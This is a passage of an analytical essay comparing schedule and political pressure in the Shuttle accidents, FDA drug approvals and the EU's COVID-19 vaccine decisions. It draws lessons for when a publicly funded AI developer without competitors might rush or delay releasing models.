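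Insulating foam had been coming off the Shuttle's fuel tank since the earliest flights, although the design rules prohibited it. In October 2002 a large piece hit a booster. NASA had classified every earlier loss it knew of from that part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly", which engineers had to resolve or show to be harmless before the next launch. This time managers only asked for a study, due after the next flight, and later postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

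Foam struck Columbia's left wing during its launch on 16 January 2003. Linda Ham, who chaired the flight's management team, asked mostly how the strike would affect the next mission, and managers declined to obtain pictures of the wing. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing its crew.

The board concluded that the Node 2 date had influenced many decisions before the flight and "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes. The caution is justified because NASA had another reason to keep flying that autumn. A delay would have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond an agreed limit of 180 days. Witnesses also disagreed about the pressure, and the board believed the ordinary workers over the managers. Its chairman, Admiral Gehman, said that every manager denied the pressure and every ordinary worker reported a lot of it (Cowing, 2003, *NASA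 Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*).

The Shuttle had no commercial competitor by the time of the Columbia accident. It no longer sold satellite launches, and Russia, which also flew crews to the space station, was a partner. Competition therefore explains little of the haste, so Columbia is a better comparison than Challenger for an AI developer without competitors.

However, there is little sign that anyone outside the programme urgently needed Node 2 that February. The White House and Congress wanted proof that NASA could keep to a budget and timetable, and one employee told the board that the date seemed "arbitrary". A government can therefore make a public body hurry even when no identifiable person loses anything by waiting.

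Three years after the accident, according to Space.com's *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*, NASA was again under schedule pressure to finish the station by 2010 and had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before completing its safety tests.

### Vaughan's explanation

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger decision and wrote most of a chapter of the Columbia report, puts less weight on direct pressure. She describes a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to regard a fault as normal. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* applies the idea to both the seals and the foam. Each time a Shuttle returned safely with damage, managers became more confident that the damage was harmless, a mistake that an agency with a relaxed schedule could also make.

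The history of the foam supports this explanation. NASA first saw foam missing from that part of the tank in 1983, and by 1992, ten years before the rush to launch Node 2, some managers were calling the resulting damage an "accepted flight risk".

But Vaughan includes production pressure among the causes, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, described how pressure and habit could work together. When engineers cannot meet strict safety criteria quickly enough, he wrote, people alter the criteria "so that flights may still be certified in time". Habit alone also does not explain the October 2002 decision very well. Managers had been getting used to foam loss for two decades, but they stopped treating a known loss from that part of the tank as an anomaly only when the schedule had almost no slack. One decision can't settle which cause mattered more. If Vaughan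 is right, though, removing the deadline would not have been enough, and NASA also needed people outside the programme to question faults that its managers had stopped noticing.

### An AI developer that needs public money

A state-funded AI developer would also be tempted to promise too much. MacAskill's AGI project and Belfield's partnership would both raise their money in stages. To get the next payment, either could declare a model ready for hospitals before finishing its tests, much as NASA called the Shuttle operational while seeking money for a space station.

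The economics could strengthen the temptation. Training a model is a large fixed cost, like the Shuttle's workforce and launch sites, and more users would spread that cost further. NASA lost money on every commercial launch, whereas an AI monopoly could probably charge each user more than it costs to serve them.

NASA also had to prepare a vehicle and crew for every flight, so its promises strained people and equipment for years. A developer with a finished model has much less left to do, so a promised release date would mainly shorten testing. But the developer could release the model to ten hospitals first and withdraw it if something went wrong, while a Shuttle crew had no such option after launch.

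Shuttle accidents were obvious, and they stopped flights. An AI system might cause harm that doctors did not notice for months or could not trace to it, so the developer might go on releasing models. After Challenger, other rockets carried satellites. If an AI developer without competitors stopped releasing models, its customers would have no such alternative and would probably demand a restart sooner.

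The House committee wanted NASA's new safety chief to have the power to halt mission planning as well as individual launches. An AI project could give its safety chief the same power over promised release dates, but the governments that had paid for the model would still have to tolerate the chief using that power.

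## Patients, deadlines and the US Food and Drug Administration

After the Challenger accident, congressional investigators wanted NASA's safety chief to be able to halt a launch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar power over medicines. No company can market a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it, however much patients or politicians want the drug.

The FDA is a useful comparison for an AI developer without competitors because it alone decides on release, earns nothing from sales, and has no rival that could approve a drug for American patients. Fear of losing customers therefore can't be why it speeds up a decision. Competition still affects it indirectly, since the companies whose drugs it reviews compete with each other and want quick decisions. Unlike the FDA, which judges other companies' products, an AI developer would be judging its own and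 would presumably be more eager to release it.

### Why officials might prefer delay

If an FDA official approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the victims can be identified, their doctors know what they took, and journalists and members of Congress will ask who approved it. If she holds back a drug that would have saved lives, people die of the disease they already had. Their families seldom learn that a treatment was waiting for approval, so they don't blame the FDA. We should therefore expect an official who wants to protect her reputation to demand more evidence than patients' interests justify.

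The usual example is thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market and received a presidential award. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* quotes a commentary saying her colleagues learned from this that there was "no credit to be gained for lives saved" by acting quickly. The institute campaigns against regulation, but some insiders agree with it. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs* quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official, who complained that reviewers were under pressure to hold back good drugs.

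Some invented numbers show how the bias works. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, so delaying it for six more months of testing would lead to 500 deaths. There is a 5 percent chance that the drug has a hidden defect that would kill 2,000 people. The extra testing would find the defect. Approving the drug now would save the 500 people but cause 100 deaths on average. But suppose people blame the official for every death the drug causes and for only a tenth of the deaths caused by waiting. She waits, because she would expect blame for 100 deaths if she approved the drug now and for 50 if she waited.

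In general, she waits when pH > vB, where p is the probability of a defect, H is the number of people the defect would kill, B is the number who die because of the delay, and v is the share of those deaths for which people blame her. In the example, the two sides are equal when v is one fifth, so she does better by approving the drug if patients and their families blame her for more than a fifth of the deaths from delay.

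The argument therefore predicts caution only while the losses from delay stay invisible. It can also predict haste, because if a drug's harms take years to appear, the official may escape blame for many of those too and so have less reason to wait.

### The AIDS protests

Levi (1991) points out in *Unproven AIDS Therapies* that gay men were already a growing political force when doctors diagnosed the first AIDS cases in 1981. Most diseases, by contrast, affect people who have little else in common. Many AIDS patients also knew which experimental drugs they wanted and expected to die before the FDA decided whether to approve them, since testing and approval usually took three to seven years.

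On 11 October 1988 the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) and its allies tried to shut down the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. The ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA* puts the crowd at about 1,500. Protesters chanted to ask how many people the agency had killed that day, and police arrested about 150 of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices*. ACT UP had prepared them with a handbook of more than 40 pages on drug regulation. ACT UP told the press that it did not want drugs without evidence of safety or efficacy, but wanted the FDA "to do it quicker", according to WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025).

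Eight days later the FDA announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses. A new drug normally goes through small safety trials (phase 1), trials of whether it seems to work (phase 2) and large trials to confirm this (phase 3). The FDA could now approve a drug after phase 2, and it expected the change to cut testing time by a third to a half.

The rule was already well advanced when the protest took place, although the timing suggests that the protest worked. The Pink Sheet's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Requires Replication of Phase II Findings* (1988) reported that the rule was requested in late July and that drafts circulated in August. The request came from a government task force on regulation under Vice President George Bush, who was then running for president. Some activists called the announcement a stunt for his campaign. The Los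 Angeles Times's *FDA Cuts Time Required to Approve Drugs* reported that the FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, denied this and said he had been working on the plan for four years. A San Francisco AIDS doctor, Donald Abrams, thought the rule only formalised what the FDA had already done for AZT, the first AIDS drug, which it approved in March 1987.

The October protest therefore can't have started the 1988 rule, though it may have affected the date of the announcement. AIDS patients had been complaining for years before the protest. In *The History of FDA's Role in Preventing the Spread of HIV/AIDS*, the FDA (2018) gives the protest more credit, saying it pushed the agency to write its accelerated approval regulations. Bush's interest in deregulation is a serious competing explanation for the 1988 rule, but competition from another regulator is not.

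The activists did not all want the same remedy. The National Gay and Lesbian Task Force preferred to expand a 1987 programme that let some patients take drugs that were still being tested. Access under the programme was restricted, and the FDA could keep collecting evidence while it lasted. Jeff Levi, the task force's head, warned that once a drug was on general sale, "there is little control over how it is dispensed".

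The FDA soon tried restricted access on a much larger scale. From September 1989 it let Bristol-Myers give the drug ddI free to patients who could not tolerate AZT. One researcher warned in the Los Angeles Times' *Widespread Use of Experimental AIDS Drug Approved* that experience with the drug was "still very limited". By March 1990 thousands of patients were receiving it. Nichols (1991) describes the public controversy that followed in *Expanding Access to Investigational Therapies for HIV Infection and AIDS*. BioWorld reported that the FDA eventually approved ddI after 180 days of review instead of the usual 20 months or more, relying on phase 1 safety trials and other early data.

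In December 1992 the FDA published another rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), which created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening illnesses. It lets the agency approve a drug because of its effect on a surrogate, a measurement that experts expect to predict a real benefit. For an AIDS drug, this could be the number of immune cells in a patient's blood. The company may have to keep studying the drug after approval or accept restrictions on its use.

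Paul Leber, an FDA division director, argued that the rule conflicted with the law's requirement of substantial evidence that a drug works. Medtech Insight's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act* reports his complaint that the agency would rely on experts' "speculations" about unvalidated surrogates.

Patients got drugs sooner and gained a say at the agency, which set out to put at least one patient representative on each of its advisory committees. It is less clear how much the early drugs helped them. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a study of FDA deadlines by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), quotes an AIDS advocate who later regretted that activists and regulators had together let toxic drugs onto the market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

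### Diseases with organised patients

AIDS might have been an exception, because few groups of patients have been so angry or so well prepared. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter looked for a wider pattern in *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002). He treated each review as a choice about when to stop collecting evidence. The reviewer learns more about the drug by waiting, but delay does the agency more political harm if patients are organised or newspapers are interested.

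Carpenter analysed the review times of 450 drugs between 1977 and 2000. The FDA approved a drug sooner when the richest patient organisation for the disease had more money and when the disease received more media coverage. This fits the idea that visible losses produce pressure. However, common and deadly diseases tend to have richer patient groups and more media coverage, and a regulator who ignored all pressure might also approve drugs for those diseases sooner.

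Pressure from patients could also shorten reviews without lowering standards, by getting the agency more money. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, studied 843 applications and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added. Activists understood this in 1988, when Mathilde Krim of the American Foundation for AIDS Research called the new procedures sound but complained that they came with no significant money. Henry Waxman, who chaired the House subcommittee on health, pointed out that the agency's staff had fallen from 8,000 to 7,200 under President Reagan.

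### Deadlines for the regulator

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which drug companies paid the FDA fees that it spent on more reviewers. Reviews had been taking about two and a half years on average, and *How Have User Fees Affected the FDA?* (Olson, 2002) traces the law to complaints from AIDS activists, other patient groups and drug companies. In return for the fees, the agency agreed to review nine in ten drugs on time, within six months for priority drugs and twelve months for others. After 1997, the twelve-month deadline fell to ten months.

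The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required the FDA to meet the deadlines, but the agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed too many.

A deadline lets Congress and a drug's maker know the day a review becomes late, which people outside the agency could not otherwise easily tell. Carpenter and his colleagues argue that the penalty for lateness is certain and quick, whereas damage to the agency's reputation from a bad approval is uncertain and may take years. Officials therefore have a reason to approve a doubtful drug rather than miss the deadline.

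The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions. For a priority drug still under review, the chance of approval was eight times higher in the sixth month than in the fourth, then fell almost twelvefold by the eighth. Before the law, the chance of approval did not peak in the sixth month.

### Whether rushed drugs were less safe

In March 2008 Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* in the New England Journal of Medicine. They had collected approval times for new drugs going back to 1950, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). They compared the drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times higher for drugs approved just before a deadline. The odds of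 a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label, were 4.4 times higher.

Clark Nardinelli and other FDA staff challenged the data, and the authors published a correction but stood by their conclusion. The FDA released its own count of 314 drugs. Five of the 88 drugs it classed as deadline approvals (5.7 percent) later left the market for safety reasons, compared with six of the other 226 (2.7 percent). In the deadline group, 11.4 percent of drugs later received boxed warnings, compared with 8.4 percent of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant.

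With so few withdrawals, the FDA's count can't rule out a large effect either. If the deadline drugs had done as well as the others, companies would have withdrawn about two of them instead of five. Much of the argument therefore depended on three drugs. The five withdrawn drugs were the painkillers Vioxx and Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin, the cholesterol drug Baycol and the antibiotic Raxar. The FDA's list shows it approved all five within three days of the deadline, two of them on the last day. Plenty of drugs with no later problems probably got their approval in the same few days, so the timing may be less suspicious than it looks.

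Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using 337 drugs and accounting for the disease each one treated. They again found a strong association, though their standard errors imply that the true odds ratio for withdrawals could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

Nardinelli and other FDA researchers examined a later set of drugs in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017). They found no link between the timing of a review and later safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) did find a link. It counted the FDA's safety announcements as well as withdrawals and boxed warnings, for a total of 123 events.

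| Analysis | Drugs | Approvals close to the deadline compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | 314 | Odds of withdrawal 2.2 times higher and of a boxed warning 1.4 times higher; neither significant |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Odds of withdrawal 6.9 times higher and of a boxed warning 3.3 times higher; both significant |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 | No association |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Safety events 1.9 times as frequent; significant |

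The evidence still shows that approvals bunch before deadlines. Drugs approved just before a deadline probably have a higher rate of safety problems, but the effect is probably smaller than estimated in 2008, and it depends on which drugs and which problems researchers count.

Haste may not have caused the problems. A drug with evidence that is hard to assess takes longer to review, so it may reach the deadline because it was already risky. Downing and colleagues found fewer than half as many safety events among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, perhaps because those were the easy cases. But FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines left too little time to consult outside advisers and made them rush the wording of labels, where doctors look for warnings.

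Informal deadlines seem to have a similar effect. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea issued almost 19 percent of their approvals in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Reports of serious harm were more common for drugs approved in these rushes, though the drugs were no more novel than others. They think officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays.

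They also explain why officials who hurry tend to approve drugs rather than reject them. The number of approvals is public immediately, and people use it to compare regulators, while side effects may take years to emerge. Companies and patient groups also nearly always argue for approval. This bias is the opposite of the one in the thalidomide story, so a regulator may be too hasty with the drugs it reviews in late December even if it is too cautious in general.

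### Too much caution or too little

The main argument that pressure corrected excessive caution is that the FDA became much faster without an obvious loss of safety. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. The FDA's cancer and antiviral divisions handle the diseases whose patients have pressed hardest, and the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours faster approval, reports that these divisions work about twice as fast as the average division with no reduction in safety.

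Other evidence suggests that pressure weakened the review. BioPharma Dive reported an analysis of 748 drugs in which 26.7 of every 100 approved after 1992 later received a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 of every 100 approved before. The researchers could not show that faster reviews were the cause, and the FDA may simply have become more willing to issue warnings.

Accelerated approval has a clearer downside. Downing and colleagues found 2.2 times as many safety events among drugs approved this way. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) followed 52 cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 33 later earned full approval, 11 left the market and eight were still awaiting a decision. Companies withdrew only two for safety reasons, so most of the 11 probably failed to show enough benefit.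 Patients had taken those drugs hoping they would work, but patients had also had early access to the 33 that earned full approval.

Nobody has weighed the gains from faster approval against the harm from rushed reviews. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they cannot observe how many people the same drugs saved by arriving sooner. They note that if regulators are generally too strict, less careful reviews in December might do more good than harm.

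When patients got the FDA more staff, its reviews became faster, with little sign that they became less careful. There are more doubts about pressure to meet fixed deadlines or to approve drugs on weaker evidence. An AI developer that promised to finish its testing in six months would face the same problem as an FDA reviewer with a deadline, because a minister could see at once if the testing was late, but not if the last tests had been superficial.

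### Elevidys in July 2025

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, who usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens. Sarepta Therapeutics designed Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy, to slow the disease. The FDA granted it accelerated approval in June 2023 for children aged four and five. A year later the agency extended the approval to older patients, including those who could not walk, although a large trial had missed its main goal. Families had campaigned hard for the treatment, and Peter Marks, the official in charge, overruled reviewers who doubted that the evidence was good enough.

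Two teenage boys who could not walk died of liver failure after receiving Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys, and in June 2025 the company stopped supplying it to patients who could not walk. In July it emerged that a man had died of liver failure in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy, which used the same type of virus to carry the gene. On 18 July the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying boys who could still walk, but agreed on 21 July and paused shipments the next evening. Parents and patient organisations protested that the boys were losing muscle they would never get back. On 28 July the FDA said shipments could resume to patients who could walk.

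The families' protests are one explanation for the reversal, and the politics around the FDA are another. Conservative commentators had been attacking Vinay Prasad, Marks's successor, who left the agency the day after the reversal and returned in August. Sarepta also badly needed the sales. The FDA's stated reason was that it had investigated the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil who had received Elevidys and concluded that the treatment was not responsible. Competition explains very little, because no other company had an approved gene therapy for Duchenne.

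The medical evidence explains well which patients regained access. The deaths from Elevidys had occurred among boys who could not walk, and the FDA did not let shipments to them resume, although their families were just as desperate. In November it formally limited the treatment to patients who could walk and added a boxed warning about liver failure. Pressure may do more to explain how quickly shipments resumed, since six days is a short pause for a treatment under suspicion.

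The families still demanded Elevidys after the failed trial, even though nobody could tell them with much confidence that it worked. They could see exactly what they would lose by going without it if it did work.

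## The European Union's wait for a COVID-19 vaccine

In December 2020, governments pressed their shared regulator, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), as patients' families later pressed the FDA over Elevidys. The EMA assesses medicines for the 27 countries of the European Union (EU). If it recommends one, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can authorise it for all of them at once.

The German company BioNTech and its American partner Pfizer applied to the EMA on 1 December, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *European decision on Pfizer/BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine moves closer* (2020), although EMA staff had been examining early data since October. Britain authorised the vaccine the next day, and the United States followed on 11 December. The EMA planned to decide by 29 December, but on 15 December it moved its decision meeting forward to 21 December. It recommended the vaccine at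 that meeting, and vaccinations began across the EU on 27 December.

The EMA decided 19 days after Britain and ten days after the United States. Part of the gap arose because the companies applied to the FDA first. The FDA took three weeks from application to authorisation (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*), and the EMA took 20 days. The EU also chose a more demanding procedure. Britain's authorisation was temporary and covered a single batch, whereas the EU's came with legally binding duties to monitor safety and supply more data.

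### Ministers lose patience

Jens Spahn, the German health minister, at first defended the wait. "The idea is not to be first," he told his EU colleagues on the day of the British decision, according to Medical Xpress' *EU defends vaccine trials as UK gives first OK* (2020). By 13 December he was tweeting that the delay could undermine confidence in the EU's "ability to act". Two days later he wanted approval before Christmas, as Medical Xpress' *Germany seeking EU COVID vaccine approval 'before Christmas'* (2020) reported.

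Spahn said Germany had about 440 vaccination centres and about 10,000 medical staff ready to start, according to the Associated Press (2020). Italy's health minister, Roberto Speranza, also hoped the EMA would decide earlier, provided it followed every safety procedure. Gerald Gass, head of the German Hospital Association, wanted an emergency authorisation so that mobile teams could vaccinate nursing-home residents before Christmas.

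In its *Update on assessment of the BioNTech and Pfizer BNT162b2 vaccine marketing authorisation* (2020), the EMA said it had set the new date because it had received requested data from the companies the previous evening. It kept the 29 December meeting in case it was needed and said it would finish only when the evidence was good enough. But Spahn told reporters he had already received confirmation that a decision would come by 23 December, and would not say from whom.

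Both the data and the pressure probably mattered. The EMA could not have finished its review without the data, however angry ministers were. But receiving the data on 14 December did not require the EMA to meet on the 21st instead of the 29th, and Spahn's remark suggests that somebody had discussed the date with his government before the EMA announced it.

The eight days may have made little difference to the epidemic. *EU set to approve COVID vaccine by Christmas* (Wesel, 2020) reports that Peter Liese, a German member of the European Parliament, argued that a few weeks either way would not change Germany's position by spring. Shortages later slowed vaccination in most of Europe. But eight days could matter a great deal to a nursing-home resident whose dose was already in a freezer, since Germany was reporting about 500 deaths a day.

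### The leaked emails

The pressure on the EMA began before any country had authorised the vaccine. On 19 November 2020, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said publicly that the EMA could approve the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines by the end of the year. Hackers stole internal documents from the agency, and nearly 900 pages appeared online in January 2021. *The European Medicines Agency's COVID-19 Vaccine Leaks* (Patnaik and Hordijk, 2021) quotes an EMA official's email of 19 November about a telephone call with a European commissioner. The official found the atmosphere "rather tense" and "at times even a bit unpleasant", and took the call as a hint of how the Commission would react if the EMA disappointed it. The official also thought that the Commission would not accept the EMA being even several weeks behind the American and British regulators.

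Le Monde reported the same call on 16 January, according to Research Professional News' *European Medicines Agency insists regulatory process was not rushed*. *The EMA covid-19 data leak* (2021), an article in the medical journal The BMJ, covers a different part of the leak, about a manufacturing problem with the vaccine's mRNA, the molecule that carries its instructions to the body's cells. About 78 percent of the mRNA was intact in the batches Pfizer made for trials, but only about 55 percent was intact in early commercial batches. The EMA raised two "major objections" with the company. By 25 November, newer batches were back at 70 to 75 percent. The EMA later said Pfizer had dealt with the problem, though the BMJ could not establish exactly how.

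The EMA and the Commission denied political interference. The EMA said that individual emails were authentic but that the hackers had selected and combined them in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Even so, the emails are good evidence that staff felt pressure and expected to suffer for a late decision. Nothing in them suggests that anyone dropped an objection to save time, and the EMA still decided after both regulators it feared falling behind. The pressure seems to have changed the date of the decision more than its content.

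### Britain as a comparison

Britain's authorisation put pressure on the EMA because Germans could watch other people receiving the vaccine. The British regulator could not take customers from the EMA, since its authorisation was no use to a patient in Germany. Deaths caused by a regulator's delay usually go unnoticed, but in December 2020 anyone with a television knew that the delay was doing harm. The Associated Press called the sight "galling for many Germans", especially as a German company had developed the vaccine. Britain's decision also weakened the EMA's best defence, because the EMA now had to explain why it needed longer when a respected regulator had already judged the evidence sufficient.

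Rivalry over prestige also played a part. Britain was about to leave the EU's rules on medicines, and its health minister, Matt Hancock, credited that departure for the speed of Britain's decision, although Britain had used an emergency provision in EU law. Spahn admitted that British comments had made the timing "a political issue for the European Union". The Commission had good reason to fear looking slower than a country that was leaving, and this fear may explain the tense call in November. It explains much less about Gass's request, since nursing-home residents would have needed the vaccine just as badly if Britain had stayed.

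The worsening epidemic may also explain Spahn's change of mind. New infections in Germany had reached a record of nearly 30,000 in a day, and shops and schools were about to close. Vaccinations abroad and the German outbreak grew in the same fortnight, so the timing does not show how much each influenced him. The outbreak would have made any health minister impatient, but the complaint that Germans were waiting for their own vaccine while others received it depended on vaccinations having begun abroad.

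### What could replace the comparison

If one developer built all the most capable AI, patients could not watch a neighbouring country's hospitals use a similar system from another developer. The developer would therefore probably face less pressure than the EMA did, at least at first, though people have other ways to find out what they are missing.

Giving some members earlier access would come closest to the British example. If a joint project lent its system to ten hospitals in one member state, patients elsewhere could see the results and ask their own ministers for the same, much as Europeans asked for access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. The EU prevented such comparisons between its members by authorising the vaccine for all of them at once. The Associated Press suggested that this may have been part of the problem, because Germany was perhaps readier to start than other members.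 Releasing the system to a few hospitals first would give a joint project evidence about safety, but would also let everyone else see what they lacked.

Published demonstrations would probably have a weaker effect. If the developer announced that its system found tumours that doctors miss, patients would know that some of them were losing out, but not which ones. They could also doubt the claim more easily than they could doubt the sight of people queuing to be vaccinated. A developer that depends on public money would still have a strong reason to publish its most impressive results.

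Leaks could increase or reduce the pressure to release an AI system. A leaked test result might create demand by revealing a capability that the developer had kept quiet about. The EMA leak mostly revealed staff worrying about quality and haste, which is a reason to wait. Politicians can also give the public a standard for judging delay without pointing to another country. Von der Leyen did this by naming a date, which let people tell whether the EMA was late.

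None of these substitutes would provide a second qualified body that had examined and approved the same system. A single developer could keep saying that nobody competent considered its system ready, but the EMA could no longer say this about the vaccine after 2 December. National regulators with enough access to test the system could change the developer's position, because one of them might declare it safe while the developer was still testing.

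### The AstraZeneca pause

Three months later, many of the same governments stopped using the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine, which the EMA had approved, after some recipients developed blood clots. The EMA opened a formal investigation on 11 March 2021. *Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022) lists 17 EU members that had suspended the vaccine by 16 March: the four most populous (Germany, France, Italy and Spain), Sweden, Denmark, Latvia, Lithuania, Ireland, Portugal, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Austria, Slovenia, Romania, Bulgaria and Cyprus.

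On 18 March the EMA said that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks. Within hours, 15 of the 18 governments that had paused the vaccine resumed using it, according to *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?* (Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden, 2022). Most pauses lasted about a week, but Denmark and Norway never resumed using it.

The German authorities suspended the vaccine because they had found seven cases of a rare clot in the veins of the brain among 1.6 million vaccinated people, significantly more than they would expect, according to Pugh, Wilkinson and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine suspension, risk, and precaution in a pandemic*. The EMA's first review had counted clots of every kind and found no excess. On 7 April, after examining 86 reports of two unusual kinds of clot among about 25 million vaccinated people, the EMA listed such clots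 as a very rare side effect. The German concern was therefore well founded, although the risk was small.

This time the comparison with other countries encouraged delay. Spain's health minister said that the clots had prompted Spain to "join the other countries" that had paused. A minister who kept vaccinating while neighbouring countries stopped would have been held responsible for the next death after a vaccination. In Italy, health workers who had vaccinated people who later died were under investigation for manslaughter. The harm from stopping was harder to see. Someone who caught the virus after a cancelled appointment might have blamed the pause, but the people she infected probably would not have.

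### Deaths from a week's delay

In *Interrupting vaccination policies can greatly spread SARS-CoV-2 and enhance mortality from COVID-19*, Faranda, Alberti and colleagues (2021) roughly estimated the harm the pause did in Italy and France. They simulated each country's epidemic for 500 days with 100,000 vaccinations a day, then again with vaccinations interrupted at the start.

| Length of pause | Extra COVID-19 deaths in Italy | Extra COVID-19 deaths in France |
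|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 260 | 130 |
| 7 days | 790 | 160 |
| 14 days | 1,700 | 430 |

Italy loses more lives in the model because its epidemic was growing faster. After the pause, vaccinating at double speed for as many days as the pause lasted roughly halves the deaths. The rest still occur because people who miss their vaccination infect others in the meantime.

Faranda and colleagues made a worst-case assumption about the clots, with six cases for every million vaccinations, all of them fatal. At 100,000 vaccinations a day, that is 0.6 deaths a day, so a week's pause would have saved about four people in each country.

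The estimates of deaths from the pause are probably too high. In the model, 1.5 percent of the people currently infected die each day, and an infection lasts about 2.7 days on average, so about 4 percent of infected people die. If only 1.5 percent died in total, a week's pause would cause roughly 290 deaths in Italy and 60 in France. The model also leaves out other vaccines and doesn't account for age. But even if the death toll were much lower than estimated, the pause would have caused more deaths than it prevented.

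The investigation produced useful evidence about the vaccine's risks for younger people. *A Quantitative Benefit–Risk Analysis of ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccine among People under 60* estimates that among Italians in their twenties, the vaccine would prevent 0.7 COVID-19 deaths for every death it caused, with an uncertainty range of 0.27 to 2.11. Several countries later reserved it for older people. They may not have needed to stop vaccinating to learn about this risk, since Britain kept using the vaccine during March and announced on 7 April that people under 30 would be offered a different one.

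### Trust before and after the pause

Between late February and March, the share of people who considered the AstraZeneca vaccine safe fell from 43 to 32 percent in Germany, from 33 to 23 percent in France, from 54 to 36 percent in Italy and from 59 to 38 percent in Spain, according to YouGov's *Perceived safety drops substantially in France, Germany, Spain and Italy*. In Britain, which did not pause its use of the vaccine, the share fell from 81 to 77 percent. Opinions of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines did not change.

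The news about clots might have done this damage even without a pause. To separate the two effects, Agosti and colleagues compared countries that paused with countries that did not, using survey answers from 35,390 people recruited mainly through Facebook. Reluctance to be vaccinated rose by about seven percentage points more where governments had paused. Albanese and colleagues found that willingness to be vaccinated in and around Luxembourg was falling sharply before the EMA's statement of 18 March and jumped by almost 50 points after it. That estimate is based on about 130 people, and the true jump could have been from 21 to 83 points.

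People's behavior changed less than their answers to pollsters. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, followed vaccination in 28 countries and found no significant difference in uptake between those that had paused the vaccine and those that had not. This may be partly because people could choose another vaccine. A study cited in *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* found that the pause led some people in Italy to switch to Pfizer's. If people lost confidence in the only advanced AI system, they would have nothing similar to switch to, so a public pause might harm a developer without competitors more than these figures suggest.

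### Members acting alone

EU countries could use an emergency procedure to distribute a vaccine temporarily at home without waiting for the EMA, as Cyprus Mail's *EU criticises 'hasty' UK approval of Covid-19 vaccine* explained, and Britain had used it while EU rules still applied there. Patnaik and Hordijk report that the Commission wanted to avoid separate national permits. The possibility that members would act alone may therefore have hurried the EMA, even though Germany, the most impatient member, chose not to do so. Spahn thought a joint decision would strengthen trust in the vaccine. He was less strict about acting jointly on supplies, and Germany negotiated with BioNTech for extra doses outside the EU's joint purchase, according to BloombergQuint's *Germany Looks Beyond EU Deal to Secure Covid Vaccine Doses*.

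Hungary went further and by early December was receiving samples of Russia's Sputnik V vaccine, despite the Commission's concerns. In January 2021 it authorised Sputnik V and then a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinopharm, neither of which the EMA had approved. Hungary also stayed in the joint programme, so it kept its share of the other vaccines.

Hungary could do this because Russia and China had vaccines to offer. A member of a joint AI project without competitors would have no outside supplier, but it might still follow Britain and use the shared product on its own authority. To do so, it would need a working copy of the model, which no member would have under MacAskill's plan to divide the weights among the founders. Members that could not act alone could get what they wanted only through the project, so they would presumably press it harder.

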